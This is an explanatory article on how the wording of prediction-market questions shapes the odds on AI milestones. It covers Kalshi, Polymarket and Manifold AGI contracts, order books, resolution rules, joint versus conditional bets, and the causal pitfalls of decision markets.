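# How question framing affects prediction market odds on AI milestones

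## What a prediction market contract pays and how its price is read

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen. A contract normally pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 13 cents as a 13% chance. Much of the betting is on sports and elections, but the exchanges also list questions about AI, such as whether a company will release a model by a certain date or when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it.

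Journalists quote these prices as forecasts. In late 2025 the reporter Rocket Drew collected several in The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026. Traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, thought AGI was about equally likely to come before or after 2036. In two Manifold markets, Google DeepMind, not OpenAI, was the favourite to develop AGI first.

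These figures look inconsistent because they concern different events. The 11% to 15% is for a public statement by OpenAI within one year. The 2036 figure is for the arrival of the technology, whoever builds it, and the DeepMind markets are about who builds it first, whenever that happens. OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it, and *Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum post about an earlier market of this kind, treats hype as a plausible motive for such an announcement. DeepMind could also be first in 2040, long after the 2026 contract has paid those who bet against it.

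### What one contract is worth

According to Kalshi's *What is an Event Contract?*, traders place orders on Yes or No at a price between 1 and 99 cents, and a trade forms when a Yes order and a No order add up to $1. Someone who offers 13 cents for Yes on "OpenAI announces AGI in 2026" therefore needs someone else to pay 87 cents for No. Whoever is right gets the $1.

Suppose a trader thinks the true chance is 20% and buys one Yes share at 13 cents. If OpenAI makes the announcement she gains 87 cents, and if it doesn't she loses her 13. Her expected profit is

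0.20 × 87¢ − 0.80 × 13¢ = 17.4¢ − 10.4¢ = 7¢.

Her expected profit of 7 cents is the difference between her 20% probability and the 13-cent price. In general, a trader who assigns probability *q* to Yes and buys it at a price of *p* dollars has an expected profit, in dollars, of *q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*. A trader who thinks the probability is 13% expects to break even. One who thinks it is 8% should buy No at 87 cents instead, for an expected profit of 5 cents.

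This is why people read prices as probabilities. Traders buy Yes when they think the price is too low, which raises it, and buy No when they think it is too high, which lowers it, so the price ends up somewhere between their beliefs. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) uses the standard finance term "risk-neutral" probability, which means the probability that would make the contract a fair bet for someone who doesn't mind risk. Real traders do mind risk, which is one of several reasons the price can differ from their average belief.

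Several practical details reduce the trader's expected profit of 7 cents or change what she is betting on. Kalshi charges a fee on trades. One formula it has used charges anyone who accepts a standing offer 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars per contract. At a price of 13 cents, the fee is about 0.8 cents, more than a tenth of her expected profit. The sceptic who buys No ties up 87 cents, perhaps for a year, for an expected profit of 5 cents, a return of under 6%. Kalshi partly compensates for the wait by paying interest on open positions as well as on idle cash (3.25% at one point, for US accounts of $250 or more).

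She also doesn't have to hold the share until the market resolves. If a rumour lifts the price to 18 cents, she can sell for a profit of 5 cents, whether or not OpenAI ever announces anything. Some of the buying in any market is therefore a bet on what other traders will soon pay.

### Bids, asks and the number on the screen

In practice, a contract has at least two prices, one for buying and one for selling. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. In an example from Kalshi's *Help Center*, buyers are bidding 71 cents for 75,000 Yes shares, and sellers are asking 74 cents for 5,010. Anyone who wants to buy Yes right away pays 74 cents, and anyone who wants to sell right away gets 71. Buying No at 29 cents is the same trade as selling Yes at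 71.

The odds shown on a prediction market website can be the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask for Yes. In 2026, Polymarket's page *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 66% for the range $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, a total of $1.056, so buying both would lose money. A No price of 37.3 cents means that the best bid for Yes was 62.7 cents. The midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3 is 65.5, which the page rounded up to 66%.

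The spread hardly matters for a favourite like that, but for a long shot it can account for most of the displayed figure. On the same page, a Yes share for the range from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion cost 11.1 cents, and the price of No implied a best bid of 3.2 cents. The 7% shown was the midpoint of those two prices. A contract on OpenAI announcing AGI within a year is priced similarly low, so a difference of two or three points between two sites may be just the spread.

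The number of shares on offer at each price also matters. In another of Kalshi's examples, sellers offer 500 Yes shares at 10 cents and more at 12. A trader who orders 1,000 gets 500 at each price and pays 11 cents on average. The first 500 cost $50 before fees, and once they are gone the lowest ask is 12 cents. In a thin book, one with few standing offers, one trader with $50 and no knowledge of the question can move the quoted chance.

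Volume and open interest also give a rough idea of how much money traders have put into a market. Volume is the total number of contracts ever traded. Open interest is the number of contracts that people still hold and the exchange hasn't settled. When a new Yes buyer is matched with a new No buyer, both figures rise. If the Yes buyer later sells her share to a third person, volume rises again but open interest doesn't change, because there is still only one contract. A market can therefore have a large volume because the same few shares were traded repeatedly.

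### Who decides what happened

When a market ends, someone must decide whether the event took place, a step called resolution. The resolution rules specify what counts as the event, which sources are used to decide, and the deadline. Polymarket tells its users that the title only describes the question, while the rules "define how it resolves", so traders who rely on the title alone can misjudge what they are betting on.

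Kalshi is a real-money exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It won approval in 2020 and opened in January 2022. Its own staff decide outcomes using the rules and source named in each contract, which can take from an hour to more than twelve hours after the market closes. They can apply the rules quite literally. In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The New York Times published a viewing figure minutes after the show, without warning that it was preliminary, and published a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first figure because, under the rules, the outcome depended on what a major news source published.

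Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency and lets outsiders settle most questions. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objector must post the same amount, which starts a second round. If someone disputes the second proposal too, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome after a day or two of debate. A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days in total.

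Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to vote. Usually that means voting for the truth. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an exception, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Voters had already rejected the claim once when holders of Yes shares pushed for a new vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. Two minutes before the end, a Polymarket employee recommended No, then saw which way the vote was going and switched to Yes, which won with 99%. Alexander thinks this is the only one of his examples where the system really failed, and he attributes most of the others to ambiguous rules. Even so, a contract's price includes the chance that it pays out on something that didn't happen.

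Manifold uses play money, marked Ṁ. Anyone can write a question there, and its writer normally decides the outcome. The site hosts long-range questions that would tie up real money for decades. The best known one about AI milestones is *AGI When?*, where traders bet on the year in which an AI could pass a long and hostile Turing test, a conversation in which expert judges try to tell the machine from a person. The March 2026 version of the page showed "2036 expected", and the May version showed "2046 expected".

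One trader explained in the comments that the headline year is an average of all the years, weighted by their probability. It is easy to misread as the halfway point, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Another trader noticed that the page said 2031 although the years 2025 to 2029 already held 62% of the probability, so the halfway point had to be 2029 or earlier. Traders also treat the option "2049" as "2049 or later", and probability placed there makes the average much later. In a made-up case with 60% on 2028 and 40% on 2049, the average is 2036, but AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2028. If the 50% chance by 2036 reported in The Information came from a headline of this type, 2036 was the average, and the real halfway point may have been years earlier.

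Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market, though it is often listed alongside prediction markets. Forecasters enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. They gain or lose points based on their accuracy. There are no shares and no spread. Metaculus staff resolve the questions, and they resolved *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* as No.

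### Three forms of question

Most questions about AI milestones take one of three forms. Two Kalshi contracts, both listed on the crypto wallet Solflare, illustrate the first two. *When will any company achieve AGI?* pays if any company, public or private, officially announces AGI before the deadline. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays only if OpenAI does. Both contracts define the milestone as an announcement, which is a separate choice from who has to reach it. The example of the third form is invented. In the table, M is the milestone, T the deadline, X a company and Y some further event.

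| Form | Example | What a Yes share returns | What the price is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reaches M by T (any-company contract) | Any company announces AGI before January 1, 2031 | $1 if at least one company does, otherwise nothing | The chance that somebody gets there in time |
| Company X reaches M by T (named-company contract) | OpenAI announces AGI by December 31, 2029 | $1 if OpenAI does, otherwise nothing, even if a rival gets there | The chance that M happens in time *and* that X does it |
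| If X reaches M, then Y (conditional market) | If OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029, will Congress pass an AI licensing law within a year? | $1 if both happen, nothing if only the announcement does, the stake back if OpenAI never announces | The chance of Y in those worlds where X reaches M |

The named-company form is a bet on a joint event, though people often mistakenly call it "conditional". AGI must arrive by the deadline and it must be the named company's, and the buyer loses her money if either fails. A price of 15 cents on OpenAI therefore doesn't mean there is a 15% chance that AGI will be OpenAI's if it arrives in time. That would be a different bet, and a trader who is sure that OpenAI leads the field but doubts that anyone will get there by the deadline should price it much higher than the joint one.

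The markets that favoured DeepMind are closer to that other bet. They are about which company will be first, and the probabilities for the listed companies add up to 100%. In Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner must achieve human-level AGI and be the first to reveal it publicly. On a similar Metaculus question, forecasters at one point gave Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. Someone could agree with all of these figures and still think the chance of AGI in 2026 was close to zero.

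## "Will OpenAI do it?" compared with "Will anyone do it?"

If OpenAI announces AGI before 2030, some company has announced AGI by then. An any-company contract therefore pays whenever a named-company contract with the same rules and deadline pays. It also pays if only a rival makes the announcement, so it can never be worth less than the named-company contract.

Traders could profit if Yes on "OpenAI" cost more than Yes on "any company." Suppose the first cost 50 cents and the second 45. A trader could buy Yes on "any company" and No on "OpenAI" for a total of 95 cents and hold both until the deadline. If winning contracts pay $1, the trader would receive at least $1, because at least one of the two must win.

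| What happens by the deadline | Yes on any company pays | No on OpenAI pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody announces AGI | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| OpenAI announces, alone or along with others | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Only other companies announce | $1 | $1 | $2 |

A Yes share on any company and a No share on OpenAI together return at least $1, so if the pair cost 95 cents, traders would keep buying it until it cost $1 or more. If *a* is the price of Yes on any company and *o* the price of Yes on OpenAI, in dollars, the pair costs *a* + (1 − *o*), which is at least $1 only if *a* is at least as large as *o*. The difference *a* − *o* is the implied chance that another company announces AGI and OpenAI doesn't.

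### Adding up several companies

With several named companies, their separate chances put limits on the chance that at least one of them succeeds. For companies with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of announcing by the same deadline,

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one announces) ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ.

The lower limit is the same subset rule, applied to the likeliest company. The upper limit holds because adding the chances counts any future in which two companies announce twice. The sum can therefore be too high, but never too low. (If it exceeds 100%, the limit is 100%.)

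In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had odds on four companies announcing AGI before 2027: OpenAI 12%, Anthropic 11%, xAI 11% and Google DeepMind 10%. The chance that at least one would do so was therefore between 12% and 44%.

That is a wide range, and the four odds alone can't narrow it. The answer is 12% if the other three companies announce only in futures where OpenAI does too. It is 44% if no two of them ever announce in the same year. If the four decisions are independent, like four separate coin tosses, the answer is

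1 − (0.88 × 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.90) = 37%.

The companies' announcements are unlikely to be independent, though. The companies use similar methods and hire each other's researchers, so if a breakthrough took one of them to AGI, the others would probably be close behind. An announcement by one would also put pressure on its rivals to claim the same. Both effects make the announcements more likely to happen together, so for the same odds on each company, the chance that at least one announces AGI is lower than it would be if they were independent.

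Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance of a boom year, in which each of four companies has a 50% chance of announcing AGI, and that in any other year each has a 1.25% chance. Each company's overall chance is then 11%, close to the Manifold odds. The chance that at least one announces is 23%, but it would be 37% if the four companies had the same 11% chances independently of each other.

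The correlation can also be negative. If OpenAI announced AGI, its rivals might dispute the claim rather than make their own, so one announcement would make others less likely. That would move the answer up towards 44%. Bunching seems the stronger effect over several years, but within a single year a rival might well dispute the claim first.

The odds for each company were also rough. A few days earlier, the same Manifold page had shown all four at exactly 12%, so traders had hardly begun to distinguish between them. The 44% is a ceiling for these four companies only, while an any-company contract would also pay out on an announcement by Meta, Nvidia or a Chinese laboratory.

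### How often OpenAI would be among the announcers

If one exchange lists both kinds of contract, their prices also give the chance that OpenAI announces AGI, supposing that somebody does:

P(OpenAI announces, given that someone does) = P(OpenAI announces and someone does) ÷ P(someone does) = P(OpenAI announces) ÷ P(someone does).

The last step works because an announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by someone, so "and someone does" adds nothing. Traders don't have to bet on this conditional chance directly, as they would in a market that refunds bets when nobody announces.

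Kalshi has listed an OpenAI contract and an any-company contract, both with a deadline at the end of 2029. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) showed the any-company contract at 57% on 28 March 2026, and Solflare showed the OpenAI contract at 44% six days later. In June, the any-company contract was at 71% on Solflare, and the OpenAI contract was at 45% nine days later.

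| Contracts on an announcement before 2030 | OpenAI | Any company | OpenAI ÷ any company | Implied chance that only others announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 44% (3 April) | 57% (28 March) | 0.77 | 13% |
| June 2026 | 45% (17 June) | 71% (8 June) | 0.63 | 26% |

Taken at face value, the spring prices implied a 77% chance that OpenAI would make an announcement if any company did. By June, that chance had fallen to 63%. The OpenAI price hardly changed, so almost all of the drop came from the rise in the any-company price. The implied chance that a rival would announce and OpenAI wouldn't had doubled.

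There are good reasons to distrust that story. The any-company market had a far thinner order book than the OpenAI one, and its prices were inconsistent. On 28 March, PredictMarketCap showed a 51% chance of an announcement before 1 April 2028 and a 48% chance of one before 1 July 2028. Any announcement before the April deadline would also come before the July one, so the July price should have been at least as high. At least one price was wrong, and their combined error was at least 3 points.

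If each spring price could be 3 points too high or too low, the ratio could be anywhere from 41 ÷ 60 = 0.68 to 47 ÷ 54 = 0.87. The same error in June gives a range of 0.57 to 0.71. These ranges overlap, so OpenAI's share of the announcement futures may not have fallen at all. The quotes in each pair also come from different days, so news in between could have affected only the later one.

The two contracts also have different rules. Under its one-sentence rule, the OpenAI contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and Kalshi checks the outcome with OpenAI. The any-company contract requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI and excludes phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI". A vague statement by OpenAI could therefore trigger a payout on the OpenAI contract but not on the any-company contract. The OpenAI event isn't strictly a subset of the other,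 so the ratio overstates OpenAI's share to the extent that traders expect a vague statement.

### The contracts for 2026

On 3 April, Solflare showed a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2026, and Kalshi's contract on any company doing so cost about the same that month. This result is stranger, because a ratio close to 1 would mean that Anthropic, xAI and Google would announce AGI in 2026 only if OpenAI did too.

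The any-company contract should have been worth noticeably more than the OpenAI contract, unless rivals would make an announcement only if OpenAI made one too. It is hard to see why anyone would believe that, since Manifold's traders put xAI within one point of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had named 2026 as the year of the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control.

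A trader who noticed this could have bought Yes on any company and No on OpenAI at the prices in the first table. With Yes at 15 cents in both markets, the two positions cost 15 and 85 cents, or $1 in total. Under identical rules, they would return at least $1, and $2 if only a rival made the announcement. If the chance of that was 5%, the expected profit was 5 cents.

Under the fee formula described earlier, Kalshi would take about 0.9 cents on each half of the trade, leaving her about 3 cents for tying up a dollar for nine months. A spread of a few cents would erase that profit. Both halves would also pay nothing if OpenAI said something vague enough to satisfy only the OpenAI contract. Traders therefore had little reason to correct the prices, and for such low-priced contracts the errors can be as large as the difference between "OpenAI" and "anyone". The nearly equal prices are thus weak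 evidence that traders saw OpenAI as the only serious candidate.

### Reaching it by a deadline and reaching it first

Kalshi's OpenAI contract pays even if OpenAI is the fifth company to announce AGI, as long as it does so by the deadline. Several companies can meet the same deadline, so their chances of doing so can add up to much more than 100%, while the odds on which company will be *first* add up to 100%.

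Leaving ties aside, the quantities fit together as follows:

P(X is first, and by T) ≤ P(X does it by T) ≤ P(anyone does it by T),

and the chances of being first by T, added up over all companies, equal the chance that anyone does it by T. In the invented boom example, each of the four companies had an 11% chance of announcing during the year. The chance that at least one would do so was 23%, so if the four are equally quick, each has just under a 6% chance of being first. Almost half of each company's 11% comes from futures in which a rival has already announced.

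A question about who will be first may also have no useful deadline. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) closes at the end of 2075. In June 2026, its forecast gave OpenAI a 21.6% chance of being first. Kalshi's prices that month implied that if anyone announced AGI by the end of 2029, OpenAI had a more than 60% chance of being among the announcers. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI could announce AGI soon after Alphabet had developed it, or announce something that Metaculus wouldn't count as AGI.

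Multiplying 21.6% by the 71% any-company price does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that OpenAI will be first by the end of 2029. The result, 15%, mixes development with announcement. It also assumes that OpenAI is as likely to win an early race as one that lasts until 2075, but a company that is ahead now has a better chance of winning if the race ends soon.

Manifold's market on the first to reveal human-level AGI does have a deadline, but with a fallback. If nobody has reached human-level AGI by 2030, it pays out on whoever has made the most progress. The price for a company X is therefore about

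P(X is first by the deadline) + P(nobody gets there) × P(X is judged furthest ahead, given that nobody gets there).

At one point the page showed 29% for OpenAI and Microsoft, listed as a single option, and 24% for Google. A trader who sees only a 20% chance of human-level AGI by the deadline would be betting mostly on the fallback. For her, 29% is largely an estimate of the chance that OpenAI and Microsoft will lead the field at the end of 2029.

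### What else the company's name brings into the bet

A buyer of the OpenAI contract needs OpenAI to stay near the front of the field, and companies' positions change quickly. On Metaculus, Anthropic's estimated chance of being first rose from 18.2% to 26.4% between August 2025 and June 2026, while OpenAI's went from 21.2% to 21.6%. If Anthropic gained ground at OpenAI's expense, the OpenAI contract could lose value even if the any-company contract did not.

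A trader who bets on OpenAI is also betting on how the company talks about AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts, from a report of the briefing, that Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, meaning OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

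Journalists differed on how strong a claim this was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took Brockman, OpenAI's president, to mean that the model qualified as AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the launch could mark AGI's arrival. The any-company rules require an outright statement that the company has achieved AGI, and talk of an "AGI era" doesn't meet that requirement. The OpenAI contract's single sentence leaves more room for argument.

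Four days before the launch, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. The article argued that he needed to deliver it before the company's planned stock market listing in 2027. If that is right, OpenAI has a commercial reason to announce AGI, largely independent of what its models can do.

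The same article describes an earnings call on which Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that for many tasks "we" had achieved AGI. He may have meant Nvidia or the whole industry, and the words "for many tasks" weaken the claim. A plainer statement from him could settle the any-company contract, but nothing he says about Nvidia can settle the OpenAI contract. The any-company price includes the chance of a bold statement from any chief executive, even one whose company doesn't build its own AI models.

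Mergers create a different problem, because the company named in a contract may not exist in the same form by the deadline. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, another Manifold market, was to split its payout if two of the listed companies merged. The Manifold market on the first to reveal AGI has an option for "xAI or another Elon Musk-led AI initiative", which would still apply if Musk reorganised his companies. Kalshi's one-sentence OpenAI rule has no such provision. If a larger company bought OpenAI and announced AGI under its own name, the outcome of the OpenAI contract would depend on how Kalshi's staff interpreted the rule. The any-company contract would avoid this problem because it covers an announcement under any company's name.

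Legal trouble can make a company more careful about what it claims. If a regulator were examining OpenAI's marketing, for example, the company would have a reason not to claim AGI publicly, even if its engineers believed they had built it. Such an inquiry should lower the price of the OpenAI contract more than the price of the any-company contract, since other companies could still claim AGI.

### Why a price for OpenAI is not an AGI timeline

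PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (February 2026) reported that Kalshi traders put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 at 42%. The article took this as a sign of growing agreement on "a late-decade arrival for transformative AI". But a price of 42% implies that OpenAI is more likely to miss the deadline than meet it. The price also excludes cases where only Anthropic, Google or another company announces AGI. In addition, the contract pays out based on an announcement rather than on the technology itself.

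If the rules match, the OpenAI price is a minimum for the chance that anyone announces AGI in time, because it leaves out rivals. Dividing that price by the probability that OpenAI announces AGI in time if anyone does gives an estimate of the chance for all companies. At a price of 44%, a probability of 80% gives a 55% chance that someone announces AGI before 2030, and a probability of 60% gives 73%. Choosing between 80% and 60% is a judgement about the competition between companies, and it changes the estimate by 18 points.

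Changes in the price can be misleading in the same way. A rise in the OpenAI contract may mean that traders expect AGI sooner, or only that they think OpenAI has gained on its rivals. From spring to June 2026, the OpenAI price rose by one point and the any-company price by fourteen. Someone who followed only the OpenAI contract would have missed the larger rise, though much of it may have been noise from a thin order book.

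## Conditional markets, where bets are refunded if the condition fails

A conditional market, also known as a called-off bet, lets people bet on what will happen if a condition is met, such as OpenAI announcing AGI. People trade as usual, but if the condition fails, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money.

The invented question from earlier was whether Congress will pass an AI licensing law within a year if OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029. A trader who buys Yes at 40 cents gains 60 cents if both things happen and loses her 40 cents if OpenAI announces AGI but Congress doesn't pass the law in time. If OpenAI doesn't announce AGI by the end of 2029, she gets her 40 cents back.

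### Why the refund makes the price a conditional probability

Write X for the announcement, Y for the law and *c* for the price in dollars. The trader's expected profit is

P(X and Y) × (1 − *c*) − P(X and not Y) × *c* + P(not X) × 0.

Since P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X), this simplifies to

P(X) × [P(Y given X) − *c*].

She breaks even when *c* = P(Y given X), for any nonzero chance of an announcement. Two traders can therefore agree that 40 cents is fair even if one thinks OpenAI will almost certainly announce AGI and the other thinks it almost certainly won't. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) makes the same point about elections. A trader can price a refundable bet on who wins if a candidate drops out without having an opinion on whether he will drop out.

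Without the refund, the bet would pay $1 only if both events happened. If the chance of an announcement is 45% and the chance of the law after an announcement is 40%, that bet is worth 0.45 × 0.40 = $0.18.

### Building the same bet from ordinary contracts

A trader can make her own refundable bet if an exchange lists two ordinary contracts, one on OpenAI announcing AGI and one on both that announcement and a second event happening. Suppose a Yes share in the combined contract costs 18 cents and a No share in the OpenAI contract costs 55 cents. She buys one Yes share and 0.4 No shares for 18 + 22 = 40 cents.

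| What happens | One Yes share on both events pays | 0.4 No shares on OpenAI pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI and Congress passes the law | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| OpenAI announces AGI and Congress doesn't pass it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| OpenAI doesn't announce AGI | $0 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

These payouts are the same as those of the refundable bet at 40 cents, with the No shares providing the refund. If *j* is the price of Yes on both events and *x* is the price of Yes on OpenAI, the package costs *j* + *c*(1 − *x*). Setting that equal to *c*, the price of the refundable bet, gives *c* = *j* ÷ *x*, which here is 0.18 ÷ 0.45 = 0.40.

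The economist Robin Hanson showed a version without refunds in the slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. People trade "$1 if there is a war and the troops move" against shares of "$1 if the troops move". If the troops don't move, both are worthless and nobody owes anything. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on Manifold's site, also proposes replacing called-off bets with one market on all the combinations of decision and outcome.

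Few exchanges list the joint contract, but traders can sometimes infer conditional odds from ordinary prices. In July 2026, a scandal made it more likely that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, would drop out. The odds that he would do so rose from 9% to 96% in a day, and the odds of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution divides the 9-point rise in the odds of a Democratic win by 0.87, the rise in the probability that he would drop out, and concludes that the Democrats' chances were about 10 points better without him. These figures imply a 63% chance of a Democratic win if he dropped out and a 53% chance if he stayed.

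The calculation assumes that the scandal affected the election only by making Platner more likely to quit. That would be a poor assumption for AI. News that made an OpenAI announcement much more likely would probably be about a technical advance, which might push Congress towards a licensing law even if OpenAI never said "AGI".

### A smaller reward for being right

The factor P(X) in the profit formula has no effect on the fair price, but it reduces the expected profit from correcting a wrong one. Suppose the licensing market stands at 40 cents and a trader is confident that the right price is 50. In an ordinary market, she would expect to make 10 cents a share. Here her bet is refunded unless OpenAI makes the announcement, so at a 45% chance of that, she would expect to make 4.5 cents. If the condition were an announcement during 2026, priced at about 15% in April, she would expect to make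 1.5 cents.

Her 40 cents may also be tied up for years, and she will most likely get it back with no gain. Fees and a spread of a few cents could wipe out the rest of her expected profit. When the condition is improbable, a badly wrong price can therefore last a long time because traders have little to gain by correcting it.

Conditional markets also divide traders' attention. Hanson points out that *N* events produce roughly *N*² possible conditional questions. Pairing ten AI companies with ten possible consequences makes a hundred markets, even with a single deadline, and most of them would have almost no standing offers.

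### Evidence and cause

Even perfectly accurate conditional prices are easy to misread as causal effects. Suppose one market puts the chance of an AI disaster at 34% if OpenAI announces AGI, and another puts it at 16% if OpenAI doesn't. Readers could easily mistake the 18-point difference for the amount by which stopping the announcement would reduce the risk.

But the same prices could arise if OpenAI's announcement had no effect at all. Imagine that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. With fast progress, OpenAI announces AGI with a chance of 80%, and with slow progress the chance is 20%. Disaster follows fast progress 40% of the time and slow progress 10% of the time, *whoever* makes an announcement. In 1,000 such futures, the numbers are:

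| | OpenAI announces AGI | OpenAI doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 400 futures, 160 with a disaster | 100 futures, 40 with a disaster |
| Slow progress | 100 futures, 10 with a disaster | 400 futures, 40 with a disaster |
| Total | 500 futures, 170 with a disaster (34%) | 500 futures, 80 with a disaster (16%) |

In each of the first two rows, the disaster rate is the same in both columns. The totals differ because most of the futures with an announcement have fast progress. A trader is right to pay 34 cents because the announcement is evidence that progress was fast. But if a government had prevented OpenAI from announcing AGI in all 1,000 futures, there would still have been 250 disasters.

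Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(disaster | announcement) and the second as P(disaster | do(announcement)), where "do" means that someone intervenes to make the event happen. In this example, the first is 34% and the second is 25%.

The prices can even be misleading about the direction of an effect. Suppose OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, so that the risk is 5 points lower if it announces AGI, in both fast and slow futures. The market price would then be 29% with an announcement and 16% without one, so OpenAI's success would appear to raise the risk even though it lowered it.

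A real market from 2022 had the same ambiguity. Manifold's traders put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight used the ordinary odds on each event to calculate a 5.4% chance without a no-fly zone. Perhaps traders thought NATO and Russian planes would clash. But a no-fly zone would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks, such as sending in tanks.

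One possible fix is to run separate markets for fast and slow progress. In the example, traders would then give 40% in both fast markets and 10% in both slow ones, and the false effect would disappear. But this would require writing resolution rules for "fast progress" and finding every other common cause. Dynomight mentions this method and dislikes it for the same reasons that apply to observational studies in social science.

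### Can anyone base a decision on these prices?

Robin Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets, which advise someone by estimating what will follow from each available choice, in April 1996. For example, a company's board could compare two markets on the company's future share price, with bets refunded in one unless the board dismisses the chief executive and in the other unless it keeps him. Hanson calls the use of decision markets in government futarchy. In *My Best Idea* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he still ranks decision markets as his idea with the greatest expected impact.

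*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) objects to treating conditional market prices as a measure of a decision's effect, using Tesla as an example. Suppose Elon Musk is a slightly bad chief executive, and there are rumours that the chair of the board hates him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, and she may damage Tesla to ruin him. Traders should then expect a lower share price if she fires Musk, even though a replacement would run the company better. Asking about a dismissal next week and a share price in six months doesn't solve the problem, because any grudge would predate both.

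Hanson first answered in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, on Overcoming Bias, that traders use whatever they know about causes, unlike crude statistical models. If they also know everything the chair knows, they learn nothing new from her decision, and the price is the estimate she needs. When she knows more than they do, he would let her and her associates trade and would announce the time of the decision in advance. One commenter replied that this doesn't resolve the Tesla example, since traders can't observe the grudge.

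Dynomight also argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the organiser flips the one with the higher price, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, B will be flipped and the first trader will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will sell, B won't be flipped and the first trader will get a refund.

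Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Traders priced B well above A until the reveal, then corrected the prices. Dynomight responded with a version that could end at random on any day, before or after the reveal, so that the distortion could last until the market closed.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, concedes that both versions produce badly biased prices. He blames the order of events: traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone decides. He advises avoiding that order. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. He had raised the problem long before, calling it "decision selection bias", and he thinks it is uncommon. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates that view with a range of made-up cases.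 Prices give the right advice in most of them, but the cases don't show how often real decisions reveal hidden information.

Despite their titles, Dynomight and Hanson both accept that a conditional price misleads when the condition would reveal something traders don't yet know. Dynomight even wants more conditional markets, provided people treat them with the scepticism that observational statistics deserve. Hanson's remedies suit a board that can meet at a set time, but not a condition such as "OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029". Years of research lie between today's price and that announcement, and even OpenAI's own staff, if they could trade, don't know how it will turn out, so Dynomight's warning applies in full.

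### What randomising repairs

A separate problem arises when experts can influence the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems likelier to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she falsely pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A, and she collects her reward for correcting A's figure.

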